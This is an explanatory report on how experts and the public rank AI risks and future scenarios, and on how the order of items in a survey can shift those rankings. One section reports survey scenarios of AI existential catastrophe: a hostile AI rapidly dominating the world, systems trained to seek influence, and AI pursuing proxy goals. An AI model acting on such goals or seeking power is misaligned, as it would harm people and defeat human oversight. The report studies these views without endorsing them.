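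This affects which risks make the top five. AI that pursues goals that conflict with people's has about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, compared with 12.8 per cent for false information. Yet of the two, only false information is in the top five by average severity. The average also treats each step on the scale as equally large, although "substantial" means up to 99 casualties and "catastrophic" more than a million. For someone who cares mostly about lives, the chance of catastrophe is therefore a better way to rank the risks.

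The ratings are also hard to compare because different people rated different risks. Experts judged severity only in areas where they said they had expertise, so 163 people qualified to rate AI's lack of transparency and only 34 to rate environmental harm. If people who study AI races are more easily alarmed than people who study false information, competitive dynamics will rank higher for that reason alone. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check this by comparing the ratings of two risks among only the experts who rated both.

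#### Three lists of leading risks

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity rating of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points and changed which risks stood out. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from about 17 to 7 per cent. With mitigations, environmental harm had a 12 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, the same as dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

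The researchers also showed all the experts all 24 risks and asked them to choose up to three that concerned them most, without ranking them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 per cent of the experts chose it. If everyone had chosen three at random, each risk would have got about 12.5 per cent. The fifth risk got 21.6 per cent, and in a panel of this size, that five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

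This table shows the leading five risks on each of three measures. A dash means that the risk was not among the five.

| Risk | Severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | Picked as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 11% | 23.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | – | – |
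| False information | 3.44 | – | – |
| Environmental harm | – | 12% | – |
| Inequality and unemployment | – | 11% | – |
| Disinformation and influence | – | – | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | – | – | 21.6% |

Weapons, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities appear on all three lists. This is the study's firmest result, though it doesn't establish how those three risks rank against each other. Each of the other six risks appears on only one list, so whether it ranks among the top risks depends on the question asked.

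The ranking also depends on how the researchers divided up the risks. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts) are closely related. If the researchers had merged them, the new category would have come first among the concerns unless more than three quarters of those who picked one had also picked the other. But Saeri and colleagues point out that weapons and dangerous capabilities also overlap, since AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs in both. Merging those two could put them back in first place.

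The study's description of its methods omits the order in which the experts saw the risks. If it was the order of the published taxonomy, the top five concerns were in positions 7, 8, 9, 13 and 20, so a simple preference for the first items on the list would not explain the result.

#### How much the experts agreed

The researchers set no threshold for consensus on severity, because the experts gave probabilities for all five levels. They report that the experts diverged most on how likely a catastrophe was. The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. For these ratings, consensus required at least 90 per cent of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent (50 in the supplement) to be exactly on it. By this rule, the experts reached consensus on 81 per cent of the items they rated "extremely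 vulnerable" but only 14 per cent of those they rated "moderately vulnerable".

Some of that difference comes from the rule. An item can have a median of 5, the top of the scale, only if at least about half the answers are 5, so it nearly meets the second condition automatically. An item can have a median of 3 even when few people answer 3.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced much lower estimates, of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but those estimates were for a much worse event, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panelists are not proven forecasters and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. The ranking could still be right if all the probabilities are too high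 by a similar factor, but it would be wrong if worry had inflated some risks more than others.

### Foreign policy experts on power and rules

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked about two features of the world in 2035 rather than a list of harms. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026, of which 237 covered every section. CFR recruited respondents from its members and from partner institutes abroad. Among those who gave details, 84 per cent lived in North America and 41 per cent were 65 or older.

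Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to say how many actors would be able to build frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems of the day. One end stood for two or three actors and the other for dozens. Forty-six per cent expected concentration and 54 per cent expected the ability to spread. Only 10 per cent placed the slider between 40 and 60, compared with about 20 per cent if answers had been evenly spread. An average would therefore have fallen in a range few people chose.

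CFR suggests that the two camps hold incompatible views of the technology. One expects AI to keep improving mainly through more computing power and data, which only a few can afford, while the other expects new methods or chips to make frontier AI cheap. But Brandt and Segal mention that respondents may have understood "diffusion" differently. CFR defined only the two ends of the slider, so someone who expected eight developers had to guess where to set it.

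The narrow majority for diffusion also depends on the age of the panel. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 per cent expected concentration, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and only 32 per cent of those 65 or older. Leaving out the oldest group would reverse the result, since about 57 per cent of the other two groups expected concentration. The survey does not show which age group is right. GO-Science expects the market for frontier AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, but its prediction concerns an earlier year, and companies, not countries.

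There was far more agreement about governance. More than 80 per cent of respondents expected countries' rules for AI to be more fragmented than coherent, and 52 per cent put coherence below 30 out of 100. CFR combined the two questions into four futures:

| | Few can build frontier AI | Many can build frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Fragmented rules** | Contested Hegemony | Fragmented Multipolarity |
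| **Coherent rules** | Regulated Bipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

These totals give part of a ranking by how many respondents expect each future. Fewer than 20 per cent expected coherent rules, so the two futures in the bottom row share less than 20 per cent. Even if all those people also expected concentration, at least 26 of the 46 per cent who expected it would be left for Contested Hegemony. By the same reasoning, Fragmented Multipolarity has at least 34 per cent. Both fragmented futures therefore rank above both coherent ones. The totals don't show which fragmented future comes first, because that depends on how individual respondents combined their answers.

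In the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents also ranked the four futures from most stabilising to most destabilising for the world. The form lists Contested Hegemony first, then Fragmented Multipolarity, Regulated Bipolarity and Inclusive Governance, and nothing in it indicates that anyone saw a different order. The names are hardly neutral, since "contested" and "fragmented" already suggest instability. Brandt and Segal's written account of the results doesn't include this ranking.

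Respondents agreed more on what would change the future than on where it was heading. More than 60 per cent thought a government takeover of a leading AI company, or a serious accident, would concentrate frontier AI, and more than 65 per cent thought a major open-source release would spread it. Some of the disagreement about 2035 may therefore be about which of these events will happen rather than what effects they would have.

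### Researchers on routes to catastrophe

An older survey asked which kind of AI catastrophe was most likely. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, approached 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 responded. They told respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future, and asked for the probability of each of these explanations:

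- A single hostile AI system quickly became capable of dominating the world.
- Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, failed disastrously once they were powerful enough.
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about, and humanity permanently lost some of its influence.
- Developments in AI made a war between people catastrophic.
- Someone deliberately misused AI in another way.

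Because the question assumed a catastrophe, the answers can't be used to estimate how likely one is. A researcher who put the risk at 1 per cent and one who put it at 90 per cent could give identical answers.

The median probabilities for the five scenarios ranged from 10 to 12.5 per cent, and the means from 15 to 18 per cent. A sixth option, "other scenarios", for anything not on the list, had the highest median, at 20 per cent. Some respondents described these other scenarios, most of which nobody had yet written about publicly.

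The means for the five named scenarios were close to 16.7 per cent, an equal share among six options, because strong but opposing opinions largely cancelled out, not because the researchers thought all five about equally likely. Almost two thirds gave at least three scenarios 10 per cent or less, and each scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one researcher.

Clarke and colleagues measured disagreement by the average distance of answers from the mean, which was between 9 and 18 percentage points depending on the option. It would have been about 28 if the panel had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. The researchers surveyed also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

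Three of the five scenarios involve AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the median respondent gave those three a combined 50 per cent. A single scenario combining them would almost certainly have come first by a wide margin. However, someone who divided probability equally among the six options would also give these three 50 per cent, so partition dependence may have helped to produce that figure.

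The respondents' jobs seem to have made a small difference to their answers. According to the blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people who worked on policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while those in technology were somewhat more worried about AI with the wrong goals. The gaps were perhaps 10 versus 15 per cent, but the scenarios were so close together that a panel with a different mix of professions could have ranked them differently.

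*Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* describes about ten rounds of walkthroughs in which the team tested its questions before the launch. But the published summary of the results does not report whether the order of the scenarios varied between respondents. The medians were only 2.5 points apart, so even a small order effect could have changed the ranking.

### Members of the British public on five scenarios

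When GO-Science wrote its first set of scenarios, it commissioned the research company Thinks to gather the public's views on them. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes workshops in three locations with 32 people chosen to differ in background and in their opinions of AI. Each person attended one workshop in person and one online. GO-Science acknowledges that the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked.

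Participants first discussed the relative importance of four factors: safety, capability, use and constraints on AI. They then read summaries of the five scenarios and discussed the opportunities, risks and plausibility of each, before returning to the four factors. In the second workshop, they reviewed the researchers' analysis and decided which opportunities and risks mattered most. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and the researchers looked for common themes. These methods show why people hold a view, but they don't produce scores for a reliable ranking. The account of the workshops does not give the order in which participants saw the scenarios.

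#### What they found plausible, worrying and desirable

Participants found the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario largely plausible, and some felt it was "already starting to happen". In this scenario, anyone can use highly capable but unreliable models. Participants also thought it would be frightening and chaotic to live in. Their hope of better medicine did not outweigh their fear that terrorists and other criminals would use the same systems.

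Across all the scenarios, participants worried most about mass unemployment, an unfair division of the gains, more sophisticated crime, threats to safety, and the loss of skills, independence and social contact. They saw job losses as inevitable and expected older people to find it harder to adapt. The opportunities they identified included medical discoveries, higher productivity and a better quality of life, but they found these harder to picture than the risks.

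GO-Science had designed the scenarios to be difficult for policymakers and left out any that were largely favourable. The facilitators told participants this, but the selection probably still made the discussion gloomier. It can't fully explain the gloom, because participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios.

Safety was the participants' clear priority. They preferred less capable AI to less safe AI, although they did not want AI so limited that it brought no real benefits. GO-Science gave AI Disappoints 1 out of 5 for capability and 4 for safety, and Unpredictable Advanced AI 5 for capability and 1 for safety. Given their preferences, participants might have ranked AI Disappoints as the more desirable of the two.

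The same reasoning does not hold for AI Disrupts the Workforce. It has the highest safety score of the five scenarios, yet it describes the job losses that participants feared most readily. One participant spoke warmly of automation that had made their own work easier and more enjoyable. A panel might rank this scenario first whether it was asked which was safest or which was most worrying.

#### Larger surveys of attitudes

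With only 32 participants, the workshops cannot show how common these views are. Larger surveys can, but many ask about AI in general instead of comparing futures. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) presents a survey with a general sample of 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. Thirty per cent of men and 18 per cent of women considered AI positive for humanity. People who expect AI to take their jobs and people who expect it to escape human control could both answer negatively, so a negative answer does not show which future a person has in mind.

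In a survey by DSIT, the British technology ministry, between November 2025 and March 2026, 74 per cent of respondents were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate. Inaccuracy was not among the main fears in the workshops. Perhaps people are more likely to agree that something worries them when an interviewer names it than to bring it up themselves.

### Comparing experts with the public

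The best comparison of experts and the public comes from studies that asked both groups the same question. Karger and colleagues did this with their three scenarios of AI progress. Both groups considered rapid progress least likely, and opinions differed more within each group than between them. The MIT study and the British workshops asked different questions at least a year and a half apart, so comparing their results requires more caution.

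Both groups worry about people misusing AI. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common concern among Saeri and colleagues' experts, and workshop participants repeatedly raised crime and terrorism. Both groups also worry that the gains will go to too few people, a concern that also appears in CFR's panel, even though the three panels had very different members and questions. Power centralisation was the experts' second most common concern, workshop participants feared that big companies would benefit most, and 68 per cent of CFR's respondents expected productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors.

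The panels also largely agree on who should act. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave most responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Workshop participants also looked to government and regulators, and expected organisations that use AI to follow the rules and behave ethically.

The clearest difference is over jobs. Mass unemployment was among the public's main fears, but the experts ranked inequality and unemployment in their top five only when rating the chance of catastrophe after mitigations. Some of this gap probably comes from the experts' questions and the workshop material. The experts' severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including financial loss and damage to privacy, but not unemployment, so an expert who considered mass unemployment a disaster had to rate it as financial loss or lost rights. Workshop participants had just read five scenarios,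 one about AI disrupting the workforce, so the issue was fresh in their minds.

Dependence on AI follows a similar pattern. Workshop participants feared that people would become lazy, lose skills and see less of one another. The experts ranked overreliance and unsafe use 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but 8th when they could pick whatever concerned them most. The severity scale has no category for lost skills or friendships either. Letting the experts pick freely brought them closer to the public, but it also let them judge risks outside their own field, which could account for part of the change.

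These studies don't show how much of the remaining difference is due to expertise. The simplest way to find out would be to ask the public, too, to pick three risks from the same list of 24.

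## How an item's place in the list changes its rank

Researchers who have tested the order of items in opinion polls, on ballot papers and in health surveys distinguish primacy, the tendency to favour items at the start of a list, from recency, the tendency to favour items at the end. In *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992) wrote that many findings were apparently inconsistent and that nobody had properly specified when to expect each effect. Which effect occurs depends partly on whether people read the list or hear it.

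### Satisficing, memory, fatigue and comparison

People who satisfice settle for the first acceptable answer. They tend to look for reasons to accept an option rather than reject it, which favors the option they consider first. On a printed list, that is usually the top item, and by the time readers reach the bottom, their minds are full of thoughts about the earlier items. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, each new option interrupts listeners' thinking about the previous one, and only the last is followed by a long pause. For these reasons, Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, predicted primacy for lists that people read and recency for lists that they hear. They expected the strongest effects on long lists with several almost equally good options.

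Memory matters when people can't see the list. They remember the first and last items better than the middle ones, because the first have had time to enter long-term memory and the last are still in short-term memory. Someone who has just listened to a facilitator describe GO-Science's five scenarios has much more to remember than someone with the short summaries on the table. Readers of full-length narratives probably fall in between, since they could turn back to the first one but may not bother.

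People tire over a long list or questionnaire. They may then rate everything low or give every item the same score, and either habit changes the results for later items. Tired people are also more likely to satisfice, so fatigue should strengthen primacy on a printed list and recency on a spoken one.

People also compare each item with what they have just read. In a contrast effect, they judge an item as more different from the earlier one than they otherwise would. A future with high unemployment may look mild after one in which AI escapes human control. In a consistency effect, they rate the two items more alike. A panelist who has just rated one danger 8 out of 9 may give the next an 8 as well, because a 4 would seem to contradict her first answer. The effect of comparison depends on which items are next to each other, so it does not in itself favour the start or the end of the list.

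| Mechanism | List that people read | List that people hear |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | First items gain | Last items gain |
| Memory | Little effect while the list is visible | First and last items gain |
| Fatigue | Later ratings fall or become more alike; more primacy | More recency |
| Comparison | Depends on the items before | Depends on the items before |

Members of AI panels mostly read the scenarios rather than hear them, so satisficing would favour whichever scenario comes first. The surveys by Murphy and Karger and their colleagues listed slow progress first.

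### Choosing from a printed list

Krosnick and Alwin tested their prediction with the 1984 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Interviewers handed each person a card with 13 qualities a child might have and asked which three were the most desirable. The card listed the qualities in the standard order for 905 people and in reverse for 446. These are some of the results:

| Quality | Place in standard order | Chosen, standard order | Chosen, reversed order | Rank, standard | Rank, reversed |
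|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 10.1% | 5 | 11 |
| Tries to succeed | 2 | 19.1% | 14.6% | 7 | 8 |
| Honest | 3 | 65.7% | 48.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Sound judgement | 5 | 38.6% | 40.8% | 2 | 2 |
| Considerate | 11 | 24.9% | 39.5% | 6 | 3 |
| Curious | 12 | 17.9% | 24.9% | 8 | 6 |
| Good student | 13 | 6.5% | 16.4% | 12 | 7 |

Reversing the standard list lowered support for each of the three qualities originally at the top and raised it for each of the three originally at the bottom. Good manners fell from fifth place to eleventh. Honesty lost even more support, 17 percentage points, but stayed first because its lead was so large. The reversal changed which quality ranked higher in 15 of the 78 possible pairs.

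When the interviewers then asked for the three least important qualities, the order made almost no difference. By then people knew the list and had already removed three items from it. Organisers may therefore get a more reliable answer about which AI scenario a panel finds least likely if they first ask which it finds most likely, though nobody has tested this with scenarios.

Krosnick and Alwin report in a footnote that the experiment did not assign people to the list orders purely at random, and that the people who got the standard order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin think this made the order effect look smaller than it was.

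In both groups, the main difference in the attitudes behind the choices was that some respondents valued obedience and manners while others valued judgement and curiosity. Reversing the list changed the ranking but not this division. Similarly, changing the order of scenarios might alter an AI panel's consensus ranking but not the split between people who expect fast progress and those who expect slow progress.

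The AI study most like this experiment is by Saeri and colleagues, whose experts chose up to three concerns from a list of 24 risks. The top five risks were within about 5 points of one another, and the experiment's biggest shifts among the 13 qualities were three times as large. Shifts that large would easily reorder the experts' top five. But parents' values and AI risks are very different subjects, and the experts had spent three rounds with the list, so its order may have affected them less.

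### Lists heard over the telephone

The largest collection of experiments on spoken lists comes from the polling company Gallup. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) analysed 548 of these experiments, from 149 telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000. Interviewers read each question's two possible answers in one order to a random half of respondents and in the opposite order to the rest.

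Recency effects were far more common than primacy effects. Significantly more people chose an answer when they heard it last in 19.2 per cent of the experiments, and when they heard it first in only 1.8 per cent. At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about 2.5 per cent in each direction, so these surveys provide no evidence of primacy.

The average effect was small, at 2.19 percentage points, and would change the winner only in a close contest. For example, an answer that 51 per cent of people choose when they hear it last would get about 49 per cent when they hear it first.

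Recency was stronger when the question was hard to understand, when the answers were complete sentences instead of single words, and when both answers could be true, as in "trustworthy or dangerous". It was also stronger late in the interview, as one would expect if fatigue encourages satisficing. AI scenarios are long and often overlap, so they have most of these features.

The wording of the question also mattered. A question that begins "Which of the following" leads people to wait until they have heard every option, and by then the last one is freshest in their memory. People can start to answer a question like "How do you feel about the president?" before the interviewer reads out any options. If they already have an answer in mind, they only need to listen for the option that matches it, and Holbrook and colleagues found less recency with questions of this kind. An organiser who has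 to interview panelists by telephone could therefore ask "How do you expect AI to develop by 2030?" before reading out the scenarios.

### The order of names on a ballot paper

Elections show whether order matters when people have a real stake in the outcome. Since 1975, California has listed candidates according to a randomly drawn alphabet. This sets the order of names in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each following district, the name at the top moves to the bottom.

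Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this lottery to study 473 candidates in elections from 1978 to 2002. They estimated how many percentage points candidates gained, on average, from being first instead of anywhere else:

| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republicans | −0.06 | 2.16 |
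| Libertarians | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Non-partisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

Ho and Imai detected no gain for Democrats and Republicans from being listed first on the ballot in general elections. In primaries, where voters choose a party's candidate, those listed first gained about two percentage points. Ballot order might have changed the winner in as many as 12 per cent of the primaries studied.

Ho and Imai attribute the difference to the effort of reading. In their model, a voter works down the ballot paper and stops when considering another candidate no longer seems worth the trouble. In a general election, she can learn most of what she wants to know from the party label, but in a primary all the candidates have the same label, so she has to know something about each of them. The model therefore predicts larger effects when there are many candidates and voters know little about them. It also rules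 out recency, which fits the results, because ballot papers are lists that people read.

The names of AI scenarios differ in much the same way. Panelists can tell roughly what "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" mean, so someone with a firm view about the pace of progress can find her answer wherever it is on the list. "Open Frontier" and "Transformation Economy" are much less informative, so panelists have to read the descriptions, and order probably matters more. This is an inference by analogy with voting, and judging a scenario's probability is a different task from choosing a candidate to support.

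Earlier researchers had reported a much larger effect for George W. Bush in 2000, when he got over 9 points more in the Californian districts where he was listed first than in those where he was listed last. Ho and Imai showed that the districts where he was first also had more registered Republicans, which the ballot order could not have caused because people registered before they saw a ballot paper. When they compared first place with all other places, the gap shrank to about one point, which could easily be chance. California draws the order by lottery only once per election and then rotates it across districts, so a single race can mislead even though the order is random. Ho and Imai avoided this problem by combining 80 races.

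### Late items in a long survey

To decide what an exam should cover, certification bodies ask people how important each task in an occupation is. These surveys are long and repetitive. Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho (2024), in *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, studied one that presented blocks of tasks in random order. Respondents rated how important each task was, how often people did it, and whether someone needed to master it by the time of certification.

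Tasks got lower average ratings when they appeared later in the survey, even among people who finished it. For importance and the need for mastery, the effect was stronger among people who quit partway. Later ratings also varied less, as they would if tired people stopped distinguishing between tasks.

If a panel rates a long list of AI risks in a fixed order, the risks at the end may seem less serious than they would have at the start. Fatigue could also create false agreement, because people's ratings become more alike when they stop distinguishing between items. An organiser who measures consensus by the spread of the ratings would then conclude that the panel agrees more about the later risks.

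Not every long survey has this problem. *Survey ordering and the measurement of welfare* describes an experiment in which researchers asked households about their possessions either near the start of an interview or about an hour later. In the full sample, the delay changed neither the number nor the value of the possessions people reported. But owning a bicycle is a matter of fact, and tiredness probably affects answers about it less than it would affect judgements about how dangerous AI will be.

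### Reading a best case beside a worst case

In principle, a judgement about one scenario should not depend on which others a person has seen, because each scenario describes a separate possible world. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) tested this in two experiments. Participants predicted product demand or the level of a stock market index, assuming that a particular scenario came true. Some had read only that scenario, and others had also read its opposite.

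*Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020) reports that people's forecasts for the best case were more positive when they also had a worst-case scenario, and their forecasts for the worst case were more negative when they also had a best-case scenario. People were also more confident in their forecasts when they had both scenarios, even though the second told them nothing about what would happen if the first came true.

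These experiments varied whether people saw a second scenario, not which came first. But contrast between scenarios can easily produce an order effect. If panelists rate each scenario before reading the next, they judge the first in isolation and the second by comparison. Augmented Growth would then seem more desirable after Take-Off than before it. On a graded list, moderate progress may seem faster to someone who has just read about slow progress than to someone who has just read about rapid progress. Letting panelists read the whole list before rating anything would make the comparison more equal, though they would still read the scenarios in some order.

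Reading two opposing scenarios can also make forecasts worse. In *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave graphs showing 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets to 68 business students taking a forecasting course. The researchers had generated the data to vary randomly around 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. A third of the students saw only the graphs. The others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, written in either a mild or a strong tone.

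Forecasts by students who saw no scenarios were off by 16.9 units on average. Those by students who saw mild scenarios were off by 24.3, and those by students who saw strong ones by 23.4, while a commercial forecasting program was off by 10.7. The researchers think people give too much weight to the latest figure on a graph. When that figure was high, the best case seemed to confirm it and the students discounted the worst case, and when it was low, they did the opposite.

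For a panel on AI, recent news might have the same effect as the latest figure. Panelists who read scenarios of slow and rapid progress in the week an impressive model is released might favour the rapid one because it fits what they have just seen, while those who read the same list after a disappointing launch might favour the slow one. No study has tested this. If so, an organiser who questions half the panel in one month and half in another could mistake the effect of the news for an effect of the order.

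### Order inside a Delphi panel

The closest experiment to a panel that ranks AI scenarios is a trial by Brookes and colleagues, which compared two orders of a questionnaire about surgery for oesophageal cancer. Of its 68 items, 38 were about quality of life after leaving hospital and 30 were clinical, such as complications. Participants rated every item from 1 to 9, and ratings of 7 or more counted as "essential". The two versions differed only in whether the quality-of-life items or the clinical items came first.

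The order of the questions affected who took part. About nine in ten patients, who had already agreed to participate, returned the questionnaire whichever questions came first. Among health professionals, 83 per cent replied when the quality-of-life questions came first, but only 52 per cent when the clinical questions did. The researchers sent a reminder only to the professionals who got the clinical questions first, which raised that group's response rate to 65 per cent. They suggest that surgeons who saw the quality-of-life questions first may have felt a need to say that other things mattered more.

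The order also affected the answers. This table shows the share of items that the median participant rated as essential:

| Participants and items | Section came first | Section came last |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, quality of life | 65.8% | 89.5% |
| Patients, clinical | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Professionals, quality of life | 56.6% | 60.5% |
| Professionals, clinical | 66.7% | 78.3% |

Patients rated nearly all the clinical items as essential, whether those items came first or second. When the clinical items came first, patients then rated quality of life much more highly, which is a consistency effect. Professionals seem to have shown a contrast effect. They already considered the clinical items more important, and the gap grew when they could compare them with quality of life. The patients' result is probably not due to chance, but the professionals' easily could be.

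The difference in ratings greatly affected which items were kept. An item stayed if at least 70 per cent of a group rated it 7 or more and fewer than 15 per cent rated it 3 or less. Among patients, 14 quality-of-life items passed when that section came first, and 30 passed when it came last, including the same 14. If chance had caused the mismatches, one would expect some items to have passed only when the section came first. This is not conclusive, because each patient rated every item, so a few unusually generous patients in one group could have raised the ratings of many items at once.

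In the actual study, an item advanced to the second round if either patients or professionals supported it. Under that rule, 48 items would have advanced with the quality-of-life items first, and 58 with the clinical items first. The two lists would have shared 45 items.

Nobody knows how much the order changed the final consensus. The researchers combined both groups before choosing the items for the second round, and later settled the final list at a meeting. They found similar order effects in the second round, when each participant kept their original order, but they did not work out what the final list would have been under each order alone. Their conclusion that order influences the final list is plausible, though the meeting may have corrected some of the differences.

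ThinkWell (2018), a research group in Oxford, registered a larger trial that could have helped settle the matter. It tested the order of sections in an online Delphi study about how to write plans for health trials. ThinkWell planned to include 385 participants, and the trial finished in October 2019. A companion experiment, ThinkWell's *Protocol Lab for Online Trials-Delphi (PLOT-D)*, compared three ways of showing participants the views of other groups. ThinkWell appears not to have published results from either experiment, so the trial by Brookes and colleagues remains the main evidence on order in Delphi panels.

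### What feedback does to an order effect

It would be natural to hope that several rounds of questions remove the influence of order, because panelists have time to reconsider. A simple calculation shows why they may not. Suppose that after each round, every panelist moves a fraction f of the way from her own answer x towards the panel's mean m. Her new answer is

x′ = (1 − f)x + fm

and its distance from the mean is

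x′ − m = (1 − f)(x − m)

The answers above the mean fall by the same total amount as the answers below it rise, so the mean stays the same. Each round of feedback multiplies every answer's distance from the mean, and therefore the standard deviation, by 1 − f. After k rounds, the standard deviation is (1 − f)ᵏ times its original value.

Suppose five panelists would give Slow Burn a probability of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent if order had no influence. They all read it first, which adds 5 points to each answer, and then move halfway to the mean after each round:

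| | Answers (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the order effect | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 14.1 |
| First round | 15, 25, 35, 45, 55 | 35 | 14.1 |
| Second round | 25, 30, 35, 40, 45 | 35 | 7.1 |
| Third round | 30, 32.5, 35, 37.5, 40 | 35 | 3.5 |

The panel agrees much more closely by the third round, but the mean is still 5 points too high. The error has also become harder to notice, because 30 per cent was well inside the range of answers in the first round and is the lowest answer by the third.

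#### When a threshold decides

Feedback can do more than preserve an order effect if the organiser uses a threshold for consensus. Suppose five panelists rate how important it is to prepare for a scenario, on a scale from 1 to 9 that allows decimals. Without an order effect they would answer 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8, with a mean of 6.8. A favourable place on the list adds 0.4 to each rating, so the mean becomes 7.2. The scenario passes if 70 per cent of the panel rate it 7 or higher, and panelists again move halfway to the mean each time:

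| Share rating the scenario 7 or higher | Without the order effect | With the order effect |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 60% | 60% |
| Second round | 40% | 60% |
| Third round | 40% | 80% |

In the first round, the order effect does not change the result. In the third round, the scenario passes easily with the effect and clearly fails without it. As the answers gather around the mean, nearly all of them fall on the same side of the threshold, so a small shift in the mean can decide the outcome.

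#### When halves of the panel see opposite orders

Now suppose that half of a larger panel reads Slow Burn first, which adds 5 points, and the other half reads it last, which subtracts 5. The halves average 35 and 25 per cent, so the whole panel averages 30, as it would without any order effect. If everyone sees the pooled mean and moves halfway towards it in each round, the gap between the halves falls from 10 points to 5 and then to 2.5, and both halves approach 30. If each half saw only its own mean, the gap would stay at 10 points, with one half converging on 35 per cent and the other on 25.

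The two effects cancel exactly only if they are equal and opposite. If reading Slow Burn first adds 8 points and reading it last takes away 2, the pooled mean is 3 points too high. In the surgery trial, order had very unequal effects on patients' ratings, changing those for quality of life a great deal and those for clinical items not at all. Pooling such groups averages ratings from two contexts, and there may be no neutral context to compare the result with. Brookes and colleagues mention a proposal to use only the answers people give before seeing anything else, but point out that setting priorities requires comparison, so the later answers may be better.

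The halves also need to be the same size. In the same trial, 40 professionals answered one version and 31 the other. If one version raised an item by 5 points and the other lowered it by 5, groups of those sizes would leave an error of about 0.6 points in the combined average.

People also differ in how much they respond to feedback. The mean falls if people with high answers move further towards it than people with low answers, and rises if they move less. For example, half the panel might be unaffected by order and answer 30 per cent, while the other half answers 40 because of the order, giving a mean of 35. If only the affected half responds to feedback, and moves halfway to the mean, the new mean is 33.75 and part of the order effect is removed. If only the unaffected half moves halfway, the mean rises to 36.25.

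The calculation also assumes that order acts only once. Participants in the surgery trial got their items in the same order in both rounds, so the order could influence them again. If each panelist forms a fresh judgement in each round and then moves halfway towards the pooled mean, the gap between the halves falls from 10 points to 5 and stays there. This repeated influence may be one reason Brookes and colleagues still found order effects in the second round.

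Discussion can be less predictable than averaging. In an experiment described by Önkal and colleagues, 59 pairs had to agree on forecasts of demand for mobile phones. One member of each pair had read an optimistic scenario and the other a pessimistic one, each written in a mild or strong tone. The effect of a stronger pessimistic scenario on the joint forecast depended on how strong the partner's optimistic scenario was, so the two influences did not simply add up, whereas they would in the calculation above.

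### Whether experts are less affected

If order matters because people take shortcuts, it should have less effect on people who know more, and some evidence supports this. Krosnick and Alwin found larger order effects among people with less education and smaller vocabularies. For those respondents, all six qualities at the ends of the list shifted significantly, compared with only one of the six for the others. In the Gallup surveys, difficult questions produced the largest recency effects among the least educated. Similarly, order hardly affected the ballot results when party labels gave voters the information they needed.

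Financial analysts are a better comparison for expert panels than people with a general education, because they make forecasts for a living. *Contrast Effects and Analyst Forecasts* examines how analysts revise their forecasts when two companies announce earnings on consecutive days. Analysts who followed both companies judged the second company's news by contrast with the first's, and did so more when the first day's news was more surprising. The effect came from the less experienced or less skilled analysts. It therefore seems to take experience in the task, not just the job title, to protect people from the effect.

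Evidence from health panels is less reassuring. In the trial by Brookes and colleagues, the professionals were surgeons and specialist nurses rating the results of operations they knew well, yet 22 of the 30 clinical items passed among them when the clinical section came last and only 13 when it came first. The groups were small enough for chance to explain much of this difference. But the order clearly affected whether professionals replied, though not whether patients did. Such an effect is easy to overlook because it changes the composition of the panel without changing anyone's opinion.

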